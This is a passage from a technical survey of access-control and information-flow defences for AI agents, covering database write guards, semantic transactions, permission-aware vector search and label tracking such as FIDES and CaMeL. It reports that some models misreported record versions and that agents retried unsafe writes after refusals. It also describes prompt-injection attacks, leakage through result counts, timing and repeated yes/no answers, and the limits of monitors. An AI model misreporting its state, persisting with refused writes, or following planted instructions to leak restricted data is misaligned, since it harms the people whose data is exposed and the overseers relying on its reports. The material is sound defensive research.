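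If somebody edits an unrelated note, only the first guard blocks Mara's edit. If somebody corrects a typo in the budget line's comment, the first two do. If somebody closes the budget, all three should. The second and third guards might look like this in SQL:

```
UPDATE budget SET amount = 40000
WHERE line = 'training' AND version = 17;

UPDATE budget SET amount = 40000
WHERE line = 'training' AND status = 'open';
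```

Each is a single statement on one row, so the database checks and writes in one step. Zheng and colleagues tried 16 kinds of operation on PostgreSQL, a common database, and forced a change at the worst possible moment. They tested each guard in 3,520 runs, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change. They also tested five hazards that the required conditions didn't mention.

| Guard | Harmless changes that blocked a write | Harmful writes admitted | Unlisted hazards admitted | Safe completions |
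|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% of runs | not reported | 54.5% |
| Anything changed | 100% | 0 | 2 of 5 | 29.0% |
| Anything read has changed | 80% | 0 | 2 of 5 | 38.1% |
| Required condition fails | 0% | 0 | 5 of 5 | 74.4% |

The second guard's 80% refusal rate reflects the mix of changes in the test, because it refused whenever a harmless change touched the record, and 80% of them did. The third guard looks best only if no one forgets a condition. For example, it let a write through when an approval had expired but its status still read "approved". The first two guards caught this hazard because the record had changed, but they missed two hazards in other tables, such as a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete.

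In that last case, making the delete statement check for references wasn't enough. If another program was adding a reference at the same moment, the statement could miss it by using a view of the database from before the reference existed. The deletion was safe in all 100 trials when both programs had to lock the file's record first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds.

The second guard also depends on where the version number comes from. When the guard used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models misreported the version and happened to give the new one. When it used the number the runtime had recorded at the read, no unsafe writes occurred.

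These rates were measured with forced timing and a fixed mix of changes, so they don't predict the rates a firm would see. When changes arrived at random, checking first and writing in a separate step caused unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. Refusals became a bigger problem under load. With 16 programs writing constantly and most changes harmless, agents safely completed 3.5% of attempts under the first guard, 33.5% under the second and 77.8% under the third. I would use the third for frequent writes with well-understood conditions, and the second for rare, sensitive writes where a needless refusal does less harm than a forgotten condition.

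The information in a refusal also affects whether an agent repeats an unsafe write. Four small models retried the same unsafe write after 48.2% of refusals when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. They did so after 1.6% of refusals when the message included the failed condition and its current value.

### Committing a whole task at once

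Some violations appear only when several steps are considered together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's entire task as a *semantic transaction*. It applies file changes to a private copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which results the agent derived from which earlier ones. When the task is ready, Cordon checks all of this together against the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the policy. It then either publishes the files and releases the messages or discards everything.

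The researchers built 45 workflows that each led to a violation. In one, a cleanup command deleted a large number of files inside a folder the agent was allowed to use. A sandbox could permit this because the command never left the folder, but Cordon counted the deletions before they took effect. An unprotected agent committed all 45 violations. Cordon stopped all of them, while simulated versions of existing defences, such as tool rules and output filters, stopped 14 and detected another five too late.

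The researchers designed the workflows around the five kinds of violation Cordon tracks, which makes that score less impressive. None of the five involves someone withdrawing permission during the task. Cordon's rules do require current authority at commit, and they limit each human approval to one action, one destination and a set time. These rules matter more when a whole task is staged, because the first write has to wait for the last and permission has longer to change. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds and left no differences, while Git's restore command left a median of 73.

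### Checking what a write actually did

Even a write with current approval can cause unapproved changes, because databases can have *triggers*, which make further changes automatically. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid, which causes a trigger to add a notification that nobody approved. Every check of the request itself passes, and the database reports success.

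Their system, EffectMatch, needs a list *A* of the permanent changes that the application approves. It runs the write inside an open transaction, records the changes *E* that result, and compares the two:

*A* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

*E* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid, new notification}

EffectMatch commits only if *E* = *A*, counting repeated changes separately, and it can establish that *E* is complete. Here it would roll back both changes. It also accepts each approval only once and ties it to the current state of the task, so blocking the vendor after approval would stop the payment.

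In three database tasks, triggers added, dropped or altered data. AgentSpec's rules, which inspected the SQL command, let all 27 faulty results through, while EffectMatch rejected them all. In 12 business tasks, EffectMatch rejected another 117 faulty results but still committed results when an agent had repeated a call without affecting the outcome. It added about a millisecond to typical business tasks.

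*A* is difficult to write. For these 15 tasks, the researchers worked out the right result beforehand from the request and the business rules. In a larger test of 206 tasks, they used saved results from earlier correct runs, which a firm wouldn't have for a new request. If Mara asks for a budget note in her assistant's own words, the firm could specify that one note should appear in one folder, but not what the note should say.

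### Effects that nobody can undo

Because a rollback can't retrieve a sent email, Cordon keeps messages in the outbox until every check has passed. The last check of Mara's authority should come immediately before sending. A mail server that the firm controls could go further by using up a reservation as it sends the message.

If the connection drops before the email service confirms a request to send, the assistant may send the email twice if it retries, or not at all if it gives up. Some services accept an *idempotency key*, a unique number that lets them recognise and ignore a repeated request. Cordon doesn't resend without evidence that the first attempt failed, and instead leaves a record for someone to resolve. EffectMatch marks the result as indeterminate and blocks any later step that depends on it.

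For services outside the firm's control, the check may happen only after the write. In a test on GitHub, EffectMatch detected all 40 unexpected changes to issue titles and stopped the next step each time, but the wrong titles remained. The remaining remedy is *compensation*, a new action that makes up for the old one, such as a correction sent to everyone who received the email. Zhang and colleagues require fresh approval for compensation, which is sensible because a correction could itself reveal that the redundancy plan exists.

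### Fresh permissions and cached ones

All these checks depend on Mara's current permissions, which can be slow to look up in a large organisation. Google's permission system, Zanzibar, stores more than two trillion permission entries in dozens of data centres around the world. It serves products such as Drive and YouTube, and answers 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, *Zanzibar*, 2019). Looking up the latest permissions every time would mean waiting for distant data centres to synchronise, so Zanzibar answers most checks from a nearby copy that may be slightly out of date.

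Checking access against an out-of-date copy of the permissions is most dangerous when the content was added after that copy was made. Suppose Mara removes Ben from a document at 12:00:00 and a colleague adds the redundancy figures at 12:00:10. If Zanzibar checked Ben's access against permissions from 11:59, he could read figures written after he had lost access. Google's engineers call this the "new enemy" problem.

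Zanzibar solves this with a consistency token called a *zookie*. When the colleague saves the figures, Zanzibar checks permissions against the latest data and returns a token containing the time *T*c. The document service stores the token with the new text and sends it to Zanzibar whenever someone asks to read that text. Zanzibar must then use permissions from a time *T* ≥ *T*c. Mara removed Ben before *T*c, so every such check reflects the removal. Zanzibar can still use any nearby copy of the permissions that is recent enough, which keeps most checks fast.

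If Mara removes Ben at 12:00:20, after the last edit, the token doesn't guarantee that he loses access immediately. A check using permissions from 12:00:12 still satisfies the rule and lets him read the document, although he could have read the same text a few seconds earlier. The service can prevent this by passing on the token from the removal itself. For writes, Pang and colleagues note that the permission check doesn't have to be in the same transaction, so a removal between the check and the write wouldn't stop the write.

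More simply, many systems store the answer "Mara may read this" for a few minutes. A cached answer isn't tied to the age of the content, so it can reintroduce the new enemy problem. When Zheng and colleagues gave their third guard a permission cache that refreshed only occasionally, the guard allowed writes after someone had revoked the permission. An outdated answer also does more harm when the reader is an agent, because an assistant that reads one passage every three seconds can read 100 in five minutes. A cached refusal is safer, since the worst it can do is make Mara wait after an administrator grants her access. A firm could reasonably accept five-minute-old permissions for a sales report while requiring current ones for the redundancy plan and for every write to the shared notes.

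## Enforcing permissions inside similarity search

Every check described so far applies to a particular passage, file or row. A search by meaning doesn't specify one, so the monitor has to enforce permissions as part of the search.

### How the search finds passages

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means fetching relevant text from a store and adding it to a model's context before the model answers. An *embedding model* turns each stored passage into a *vector*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors. It also turns the question into a vector, and the search returns the *k* passages whose vectors are nearest to it. In the examples below, *k* is ten.

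Comparing the question with every vector is slow in a large store, so most systems build an *index*. In a common kind called HNSW, each vector has links to some of its neighbours. The search follows these links towards the question and keeps a list of the best candidates it has found. A longer list takes more time but misses fewer of the nearest passages. *Recall* is the share of the nearest passages that the search finds. When the search enforces permissions, recall is measured only over passages the user may read.

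Distance has nothing to do with permission. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the condition for a secure search as

{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

The search may return a document only if it is relevant enough to the query and the policy lets the user read it. These two tests can run in either order, but the order has a large effect on speed and recall.

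### Filtering after the search

The simplest method is to run an ordinary search and then remove the results Mara isn't allowed to read. It needs only one index and one copy of each vector.

Mara may read 400 of the 10,000 passages, or 4%. If each of the ten nearest passages has a 4% chance of being one she may read, an average of 0.4 passages remain after filtering, and the chance that none remain is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. When none remain, the assistant might tell her that the firm has no documents on the subject.

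The search can compensate by fetching more candidates. If a user may read a share *s* of the passages, the search needs about *k*/*s* candidates on average to get *k* permitted results. For Mara, that is 10/0.04 = 250. A batch of 250 candidates contains at least ten passages she may read slightly more than half the time. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 390 candidates.

These figures assume that permission and relevance are independent, so that Mara can read 4% of the passages near any question. If she asks about her own project, she can perhaps read 40% of the nearest passages, and 25 candidates are enough. If she asks about executive pay, the share might be 0.5%, and the search would need 2,000 candidates. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,000 as a typical upper limit for the candidate list in databases such as pgvector, a vector extension for PostgreSQL. A single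 search about executive pay would therefore usually return too few passages that she can read.

Arceo and Narsing measured a much steeper decline when they filtered the results of a search that fetched five times as many candidates as it needed. Recall was 1.000 with 100 passages in the store, 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. A fixed share of forbidden passages wouldn't cause this by itself, because if 4% of passages are permitted, the search needs 250 candidates even in a store of a million. The exact tenfold steps probably come from how they built the test, so the result is better evidence that this method can fail badly than of how badly it would fail in a real firm.

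If a bug disables the filter, on average 9.6 of Mara's ten results will be forbidden passages. Even when the filter works, the search program handles forbidden text before removing it, and that text may end up in a log or a cache.

### Filtering before or during the search

The monitor can apply the permissions first by looking up Mara's 400 passages and comparing the question with each of them. Her recall is then 100%, and the search never touches a forbidden vector. This is also fast for a small set. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) found in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* that a plain scan was faster than HNSW until the set reached 2,600 to 3,000 vectors, depending on the dataset. A plain scan is therefore enough for Mara's searches, but an employee who may read 400,000 passages in a store of a million needs an index.

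Filtering during the search means following the links of a shared index while keeping only permitted vectors. Permitted vectors may be linked mainly through forbidden ones, so a search that skips the forbidden ones can get stuck. ACORN, an index design from 2024, gives each vector a longer list of neighbours to keep the permitted ones connected. The list grows by a factor of 1/s, where s is the smallest share of the vectors that any role may read. If s is 4%, the factor is 25, so 16 links per vector become 400.

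On one of Han and colleagues' datasets, the most restricted role could read so little of the data that ACORN's factor would have been 23,810. They set it to 12 instead. For roles that could read less than a twelfth of the data, they scanned the permitted vectors directly. With this setup, ACORN's recall was between 0.94 and 0.97, while a lighter version stayed below 0.40.

Some databases accept the permission rule as part of the query, a technique called *predicate pushdown*. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that support it, including pgvector, and say that it keeps recall perfect at any size. But Zhong and colleagues use PostgreSQL's row-level security with pgvector as their example of filtering after the search. A product that accepts the rule may still apply it after the search, so a firm should measure recall using an account with few permissions.

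### A separate index for each role

With one index per role, an analyst's search runs only on passages that analysts may read. The search needs no filter, but the system stores a separate copy of each passage for every role that may read it. This took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a single index in Zhong and colleagues' tests, and Han and colleagues calculated 5.3 to 15.1 times for theirs. A user with several roles needs several searches, or an index for that exact combination of roles. An index for every combination took between 75 and 408 times the storage in the three of Zhong and colleagues' tests where users could have more than one role.

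The methods compare as follows for Mara's search. The recall figures for filtering after the search come from the 4% calculation, and the relative time from a cost formula that Han and colleagues fitted to their own machine.

| Method | Storage | Time | Recall | Exposed if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter afterwards, 10 candidates | 1× | one ordinary search | 4% | any of the 10,000 passages |
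| Filter afterwards, 250 candidates | 1× | about 20 ordinary searches | about 88% | any of the 10,000 passages |
| Scan permitted passages only | 1× | less than an ordinary search | 100% | whatever is wrongly on the permitted list |
| Filter during the search (ACORN) | 1×, plus longer neighbour lists | depends on the share permitted | 94–97% in Han and colleagues' test | any of the 10,000 passages |
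| Index per role | 3.5–15× | one ordinary search | at least 99% in Han and colleagues' test | one role's passages |

Keeping a separate index for each role fails when the system sends a request to the wrong index. If it sends Ben's question to Mara's index, all the results may be passages he isn't allowed to read, including the redundancy plan, but the search can't return anything outside that index.

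### HoneyBee

HoneyBee is a compromise between one shared index and a separate index for each role. It divides the collection into overlapping *partitions*, each with its own index, and copies a passage into several partitions when the gain in speed justifies the extra storage.

Its algorithm starts with every passage in one partition. It then takes the largest partition that serves more than one role and moves roles out of it into a new one. At each step it picks the role whose move is estimated to save the most search time per unit of added storage, and it stops when it reaches the storage limit. Suppose analysts can read 400 passages and personnel staff can read 600, with 100 in common. A partition for both holds 900 passages, and analysts can read 44% of them. Splitting it duplicates the 100 shared passages, but each group then searches only text it is allowed to read.

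HoneyBee estimates the time to search a partition π as

log |π| · (*a* · *ef* + *b*)

where |π| is the number of vectors, *ef* is the length of the candidate list, and *a* and *b* are constants measured on the machine. A lower share of permitted passages requires a larger *ef*, which is why mixed partitions are slow. The logarithm also explains why HoneyBee keeps all of a role's passages together. Searching two partitions costs log |π₁| + log |π₂|, which is usually more than searching one partition that contains both. At query time a routing table selects the partitions for the user's roles, and a filter removes forbidden passages from mixed ones.

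Zhong and colleagues tested this on a million rows of Wikipedia text, with 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. The table compares HoneyBee with one pgvector index and PostgreSQL's row-level security, with recall held at 0.95:

| Structure of permissions | Average share readable | Storage with an index per role | HoneyBee's storage | HoneyBee's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 1.4× | 6 times as fast |
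| Random, up to three roles | 5.4% | 3.8× | 1.9× | 1.3 times |
| Two levels of roles, up to three per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | 3.0× | more than twice |
| Two levels of roles, up to nine per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | 3.2× | little gain |

The hierarchy is closest to Mara's 4%, and it produced the best result because roles in different branches share few passages. Randomly assigned permissions left no clean way to split the collection. Filtering after the search already worked well when users could read more than a quarter of the collection. All four sets of permissions were synthetic, so a firm would have to test its own before expecting a sixfold gain.

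### Indexes built from identical permissions

VEDA, a system by Han and colleagues, starts by dividing passages into *blocks*. It puts passages in the same block only if exactly the same roles may read them. In theory, 82 roles could produce more than 10²⁴ blocks, but the team's three datasets, with 64 to 87 roles each, had between 641 and 757 different permission sets.

VEDA then combines blocks in two ways. It can *copy* a block into a group that fewer roles may read. If analysts and personnel staff may both read block A but only analysts may read block B, copying A into B lets analysts search one index instead of two, and they may read everything in it. Copying uses extra storage. VEDA can also *merge* two blocks, which uses no extra storage but may mix in passages that some roles are not allowed to read. It makes the most useful copies first, until it reaches the storage limit, and then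 merges small blocks. It builds HNSW indexes for the large groups and scans the small ones.

To estimate how much extra work mixing causes, VEDA divides the number of vectors in an index by the number a role may read and rounds up. If the whole collection is in one index, this *inflation factor* is 10,000/400 = 25 for Mara, so an HNSW list of 100 candidates would have to grow to 2,500. Han and colleagues found that search time rises almost linearly with the length of this list, and their formula gives the estimate of about 20 ordinary searches.

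VEDA avoids some of this work by searching the fully permitted groups first. Suppose the tenth-best passage found there is at distance 0.3 from the question. VEDA then makes a short search of a mixed index. If the tenth candidate there is no closer than 0.3, the rest are unlikely to improve the answer, so the search stops. Otherwise, VEDA continues with the longer list. In the tests, the short search was enough in at least 68% of visits to mixed indexes.

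The researchers compared VEDA with HoneyBee and with SIEVE, which builds indexes for the filters that were most useful in past queries. Each had a target of 10% more storage than a single index. The speeds are averages over six candidate-list lengths:

| Dataset | Vectors | Roles | Storage with an index per role | VEDA against HoneyBee | VEDA against SIEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT-1M, images | 1,000,000 | 82 | 11.4× | 13.2 times as fast | 2.2 times |
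| PAPER, text | 2,029,997 | 87 | 5.3× | 42.6 times | 5.6 times |
| AMZN, book reviews | 212,404 | 64 | 15.1× | 8.7 times | 2.6 times |

The 10% limit favours VEDA, whose advantage was largest when storage was tight, whereas HoneyBee's own best result used 40% extra storage. Han and colleagues also generated the permissions, though from a benchmark of organisational roles. They ran only 100 queries per workload, repeating each test ten times. When users combined several roles and could read most of the data, VEDA was only about as fast as SIEVE. VEDA also needed a second index of the whole collection for queries that covered more than 80% of it.

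Recall may matter more to Mara than speed. By default, the researchers took every test question from data the role could read. When they took the questions from outside that data on SIFT-1M, recall fell to between 0.90 and 0.93 for HoneyBee and the single filtered index, but stayed at 0.99 or above for VEDA. Mara's question about executive pay also falls outside the data she can read. High recall has limited value for such a question because the nearest passages she is permitted to read may have little to do with the subject.

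VEDA took between 77 and 1,339 seconds to organise the data in the million-vector dataset. A faster variant, EffVEDA, considers fewer combinations and took between 2 and 4 seconds, with only slightly slower searches on two of the three datasets.

### One service for several tenants

Arceo and Narsing, both at Red Hat, designed a way to keep data separate between *tenants*, the customers or departments that share a system. They built it into OGX (formerly Llama Stack), an open-source server for AI applications. When a passage enters the store, OGX marks it with its owner's attributes. When a user sends a query, OGX first checks whether they may search that store, then filters out individual passages they may not see. The database does this filtering if it can. Otherwise, OGX does it after the database returns its results.

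The researchers created three tenants, for finance, engineering and legal, with 100 documents each. They ran 300 queries in which a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. Without the checks, between 98% and 100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden passage. With the checks, none did. Another 90 queries contained prompt injections, such as instructions to override the rules. These retrieved forbidden passages 62% to 80% of the time without the checks. They never did so with the checks, because the filter depends on the user's identity and not on the wording of the query.

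A correct filter with correct ownership marks must score zero on this test, so the result mainly confirms that the code works. The timing is more informative. The checks added about 19 milliseconds, including 14 to contact the login service and less than one to evaluate the policy, while the model took several seconds to answer.

The filter gave the same protection whether the user's own program or the server ran the agent, but a modified program could call an unfiltered search instead. Running the agent on the server prevents this, though in these tests it added about three seconds per answer and roughly halved the number of requests handled under heavy load.

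Checking the search results may not be enough if the system then follows links from a retrieved passage to related ones. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a defence called Retrieval Pivot that checks permission again at every link. Without this check, the assistant could follow a link from a sales report that Ben is allowed to read to the redundancy plan, which is closed to him.

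### Permissions copied into the index

Arceo and Narsing's guarantee assumes that a document's ownership never changes after it enters the store, but in most firms it does. The plan's real permissions are in the document system where it was written, and the index has a copy of them. When an administrator removes Mara from the plan's readers, the copy still includes her until it is updated.

Search products commonly reread the source's permissions on a schedule, and some also receive a notice whenever a permission changes. If a product rereads permissions every four hours, a withdrawn permission stays in effect for two hours on average and four at most, plus the time the update takes. Notices shorten this delay to seconds or minutes, but a lost notice leaves the index wrong, so a firm that relies on them still needs to periodically compare all the permissions in the index with those in the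 source.

If the index lists the groups allowed to read a document instead of individual readers, and the search looks up Mara's groups at each query, her move to another project takes effect at the next search. OGX does something similar by building its filter from the user's current attributes. A change to the document's own permissions still doesn't affect searches until the index is updated.

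Copies of the passages make revocation harder. In VEDA, a passage whose readers change belongs in a different block, so it must be removed from every index that contains a copy of its old block. VEDA searches fully permitted indexes without a filter, so it would return any matching copy left behind. Han and colleagues list efficient updating after revocations as an open problem. HoneyBee can add or remove roles without rebuilding everything. In its tests, searches stayed about as fast as after a full rebuild when fewer than five roles were added, but slowed when more were added.

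A firm can also use the copied permissions to find candidates, then check permissions for the final ten in the source system just before their text enters the context. This catches withdrawn permissions and takes ten lookups, which can run at the same time. However, it doesn't help when the copied permissions are missing newly granted access. If Mara gained access to a pension agreement this morning and the index hasn't been updated, the search will exclude the agreement before the source system is checked.

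### What a correct filter can still reveal

The vectors themselves need protection because researchers have trained models that can reconstruct part of a text from its vector, and sometimes nearly all of a short passage. If Ben can't open the plan but can download a backup of the index, he may be able to recover some of the plan's text. The firm should give each vector the same permissions as its passage, including in exports and debugging tools. Some schemes try to control access by transforming the vectors geometrically, but a transformation that preserves the distances a search needs also preserves information about which passages are alike.

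The number of results can also reveal that forbidden passages exist. Suppose Ben asks for ten passages about redundancies in Leeds and gets two. If the system retrieves ten candidates and then removes those he isn't allowed to read, he can infer that eight forbidden passages were close to his question. The system can hide the count by fetching more candidates until he has ten, but this takes longer, so he may learn the same thing from the delay.

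VEDA's shortcut could also have this effect, because the length of its search depends partly on how close the forbidden passages in a mixed index are to the question. Han and colleagues don't measure whether a user could detect the difference, and Arceo and Narsing exclude timing attacks from their guarantee. Scanning only permitted passages largely avoids both problems, because forbidden passages then affect neither the count nor the amount of work.

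Finally, passages that Ben is allowed to read can together reveal a fact that he isn't allowed to know. For example, he might have access to a cleaning contract for the Leeds office that ends in March, a notice to the landlord, and a request to move the office's computers to York. None mentions redundancies, but anyone who reads all three could guess that they are planned. Ben could have found the passages by hand, but an assistant can retrieve and connect them in a single answer.

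Permission checks can't prevent this, because every access is allowed. Xu and colleagues call the result "mosaic disclosure" and describe one defence, SEAL-Tag, which tracks the evidence used across a series of questions. Of the 56 studies in their survey that mainly propose defences, only two propose protection against attacks spread over many unknown queries. A firm could write a rule against showing one person all three passages, but somebody would have to recognise the dangerous combination first. Labels on the retrieved text wouldn't help, because none of the three passages would have a restrictive label.

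## Tracking restricted data after the model has read it

Labels are more useful when at least one passage is restricted. Suppose Mara asks her assistant to tell Ben why next year's training budget is smaller. The assistant reads a sales report, which both of them may read, and the redundancy plan, which only Mara may read. It writes to Ben that training will cost €40,000 less because 40 people are leaving. Mara may read both passages and send Ben messages, so a monitor that checks each access separately allows every step. Ben still learns about the redundancies, even though no attacker was involved and every permission was correct.

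*Information-flow control* tracks data by attaching a label to each piece, combining the labels whenever a program combines the data, and checking the resulting label before any data leaves the system. Tether's file labels are one version of this method.

### How labels combine

A label can be a list of the people who may read something. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine such lists by intersection. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, anything derived from both *x* and *y* gets the label

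*R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

If we consider only Mara and Ben, the sales report has the label {Mara, Ben} and the plan has {Mara}. The message draws on both, so its label is {Mara, Ben} ∩ {Mara} = {Mara}. Before the assistant sends it, the monitor looks up *C*, the set of people who can read the destination, and allows the message only if *C* ⊆ {Mara}. The monitor blocks the assistant from sending the message to Ben or posting it in the shared notes, but lets the assistant save it in Mara's private drafts.

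Trust labels combine the other way, by union. If an outsider could have written one email in the assistant's context, an outsider could have influenced anything the assistant writes afterwards. Many systems simplify this to two labels, trusted and untrusted, and refuse consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the context.

The two kinds of label prevent different failures. With only the reader check, planted text can still make the assistant email the plan, but only to people allowed to read it. The trust check alone doesn't stop the assistant from sending the plan to Ben by mistake, as it did with the budget message.

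### What a monitor can't learn from one run

Ideally, nothing Ben receives would depend on the plan at all. A monitor can't enforce exactly that by watching the assistant work. Suppose two assistants each read the plan and then send Ben a meeting time:

| | The plan closes the Leeds office | The plan keeps it open |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A writes | "Meeting at 10" | "Meeting at 10" |
| Assistant B writes | "Meeting at 10" | "Meeting at 11" |

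Assistant A reveals nothing, while assistant B tells anyone who knows its habit whether Leeds will close. If the plan closes Leeds, both assistants read the same text and send the same message, so a monitor that has access only to this run cannot distinguish them.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before a forbidden one. The monitor has to judge each run without comparing it to other possible runs or knowing what will happen next. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only *safety properties*, which say that some bad thing never happens. Access control qualifies because the bad thing is one forbidden access. The two kinds of requirement have different forms:

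safety: for every run *s*, *s* is acceptable

independence: for every two runs *s* and *t* that differ only in the restricted text, Ben sees the same in both

Stopping a run can never break a safety property, but it can break independence. If an assistant picks 10 or 11 at random, whatever the plan says, its messages reveal nothing about the plan. If a monitor stopped every run in which Leeds closes and the message contains 11, and every run in which Leeds stays open and the message contains 10, the remaining runs would be exactly those of assistant B, and the message would reveal whether Leeds closes.

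Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule instead. One example in the paper forbids sending any message after reading any file. Labels are less restrictive because they block only messages to people outside the combined label. But they would still stop assistant A from sending Ben a harmless meeting time after it had read the plan.

Schneider's analysis assumes that the monitor can prevent any action it observes. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extends the analysis to systems where the monitor can observe some actions but not prevent them. For example, labels can't prevent Mara from retyping part of the plan into a chat program that the firm can log but not block.

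### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that labels every message, tool call, argument and tool result. Since nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used, FIDES gives each response the combined label of the whole context. It checks that label, and the labels of the arguments, just before each tool call.

On its own, this would prevent the assistant from sending Ben anything it wrote after reading the plan. To avoid this, when a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. A second model without access to tools can work on the contents and put its answer in another variable. This adapts the *Dual LLM* pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

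Suppose Mara asks for two things, a message to Ben with the sales figures and a cost estimate for herself. The label of the planning model's context stays at {Mara, Ben} throughout:

| Step | What the planning model sees | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sales report | the text | – |
| Read the redundancy plan | `#plan` | – |
| Have the second model estimate the cost from `#plan` | `#estimate` | – |
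| Send the sales figures to Ben | the figures | allowed |
| Send `#estimate` to Mara | `#estimate` | allowed |
| Send `#estimate` to Ben | `#estimate` | refused |

The variable `#estimate` inherits the label {Mara} from the plan. FIDES replaces the variable name with the real text only when it makes the tool call, so the planning model can deliver the estimate without reading it.

Some tasks require the planning model to know something about the hidden text. For example, Mara might ask the assistant to book a room in York if the plan closes Leeds. FIDES can limit the second model to answering "yes" or "no" and then show that answer to the planning model. The answer's label records its type as well as who may read it, so a policy can be more lenient with a yes or no than with free text, because a one-word answer can't contain a planted instruction.

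Restricted facts can still leak through a series of short answers. In a firm of 500 employees, nine yes-or-no questions are enough to find out exactly how many will lose their jobs, because nine answers can distinguish 2⁹ = 512 possibilities. A firm that releases such answers would have to limit the number released about each document.

FIDES also doesn't track some of the information that a choice can carry. Suppose two meeting notices, one for 10 and one for 11, are stored in variables that Ben may read. If the assistant reads the plan and uses it to pick a notice, the notice still passes a check of its own label. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, *explicit secrecy*, which covers the data an action passes on but not what an observer can infer from which action the agent chose. They argue that covering the choice too would effectively ban nearly every publicly visible action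 after a confidential read.

### How FIDES performed

The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They compared it with a basic agent that puts every tool result into its context. The table gives the number of successful attacks and, for runs without an attack, the percentage of tasks completed in each of the benchmark's four settings:

| | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
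|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped the attacks in both designs, so hidden variables mainly affected how many tasks the agent could still complete. With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average. It did worse on travel, where the policy allowed most tools even after untrusted reads. The checks therefore reduced the basic agent's task completion only slightly, while GPT-4o's trouble with variables reduced FIDES's by more. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%, and its average lead over the basic agent doubled to 16 points. Both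 models are now old, and newer ones would probably handle variables even better.

The zeros depend on some manual sorting. AgentDojo's own scorer counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The researchers inspected the flagged cases and excluded those where the monitor had blocked the action, the policy permitted it, or the attack had only altered some text. They also marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a firm wouldn't know in advance where an attacker will write.

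The more important limitation for Mara and Ben is that the tests hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The tests also left out the restricted answer types. The results are good evidence that FIDES can stop planted text from directing an agent, but they don't measure how much useful work the agent can do while keeping secrets from some of its users.

### Fixing the plan before reading

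CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses similar ideas but settles the sequence of actions earlier. Costa and colleagues describe its planner as one that writes code, and Palumbo and colleagues describe a process that plans first and executes afterwards. For Mara's estimate, such a plan might be:

```
plan     = read("redundancy plan")
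estimate = ask_isolated_model("What will this cost?", plan)
send(estimate, to="Mara")
```

The planning model writes these lines from Mara's request alone, so a sentence planted in the redundancy plan can corrupt the estimate but can't add a fourth line that sends it to Ben. Because the program names each value, the system can also copy the redundancy plan's label to `estimate` and check it when the program calls `send`.

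FIDES lets the model choose its next step after each result, while CaMeL's fixed program has to anticipate what the results might be. If the redundancy plan refers to a pension agreement that nobody mentioned in the request, the program has no line for reading it. CaMeL also can't correct a mistaken request. If Mara mistakenly asks for the estimate to go to Ben, the program's last line will send it to him, and only a reader check can stop it.

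### Following data from one agent to another

Labels in one agent's context don't help if a second agent receives the text without them. FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues tested against prompt instructions, keeps a graph of events for the whole system. Each message, tool call and result is a point in the graph, with an arrow from every earlier event that may have influenced it. An event counts as carrying restricted data if it read that data directly or depends on another event that carries it. FORGE can follow these arrows through any number of agents, so the firm doesn't have to write a separate rule for each chain length.

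Suppose Mara's assistant starts two helpers at the same time. One reads the redundancy plan at 10:00, and the other reads the sales report and writes to Ben at 10:01. An ordinary log lists the reading of the plan before the message, so a rule based on the order of events would block the message. In FORGE's graph, no arrow leads from the plan to the second helper, so the message can go out. If the first helper sends its findings to the second, an arrow connects them and FORGE can block the message.

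The graph also shows which agent an approval belongs to. In the drug-safety test, each new session of the agent that queried the government database needed its own approval. FORGE blocked 40 requests that lacked one. The agents then asked for approval and tried again. They reached the correct answer in all 15 trials, as they had without FORGE, and the average time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

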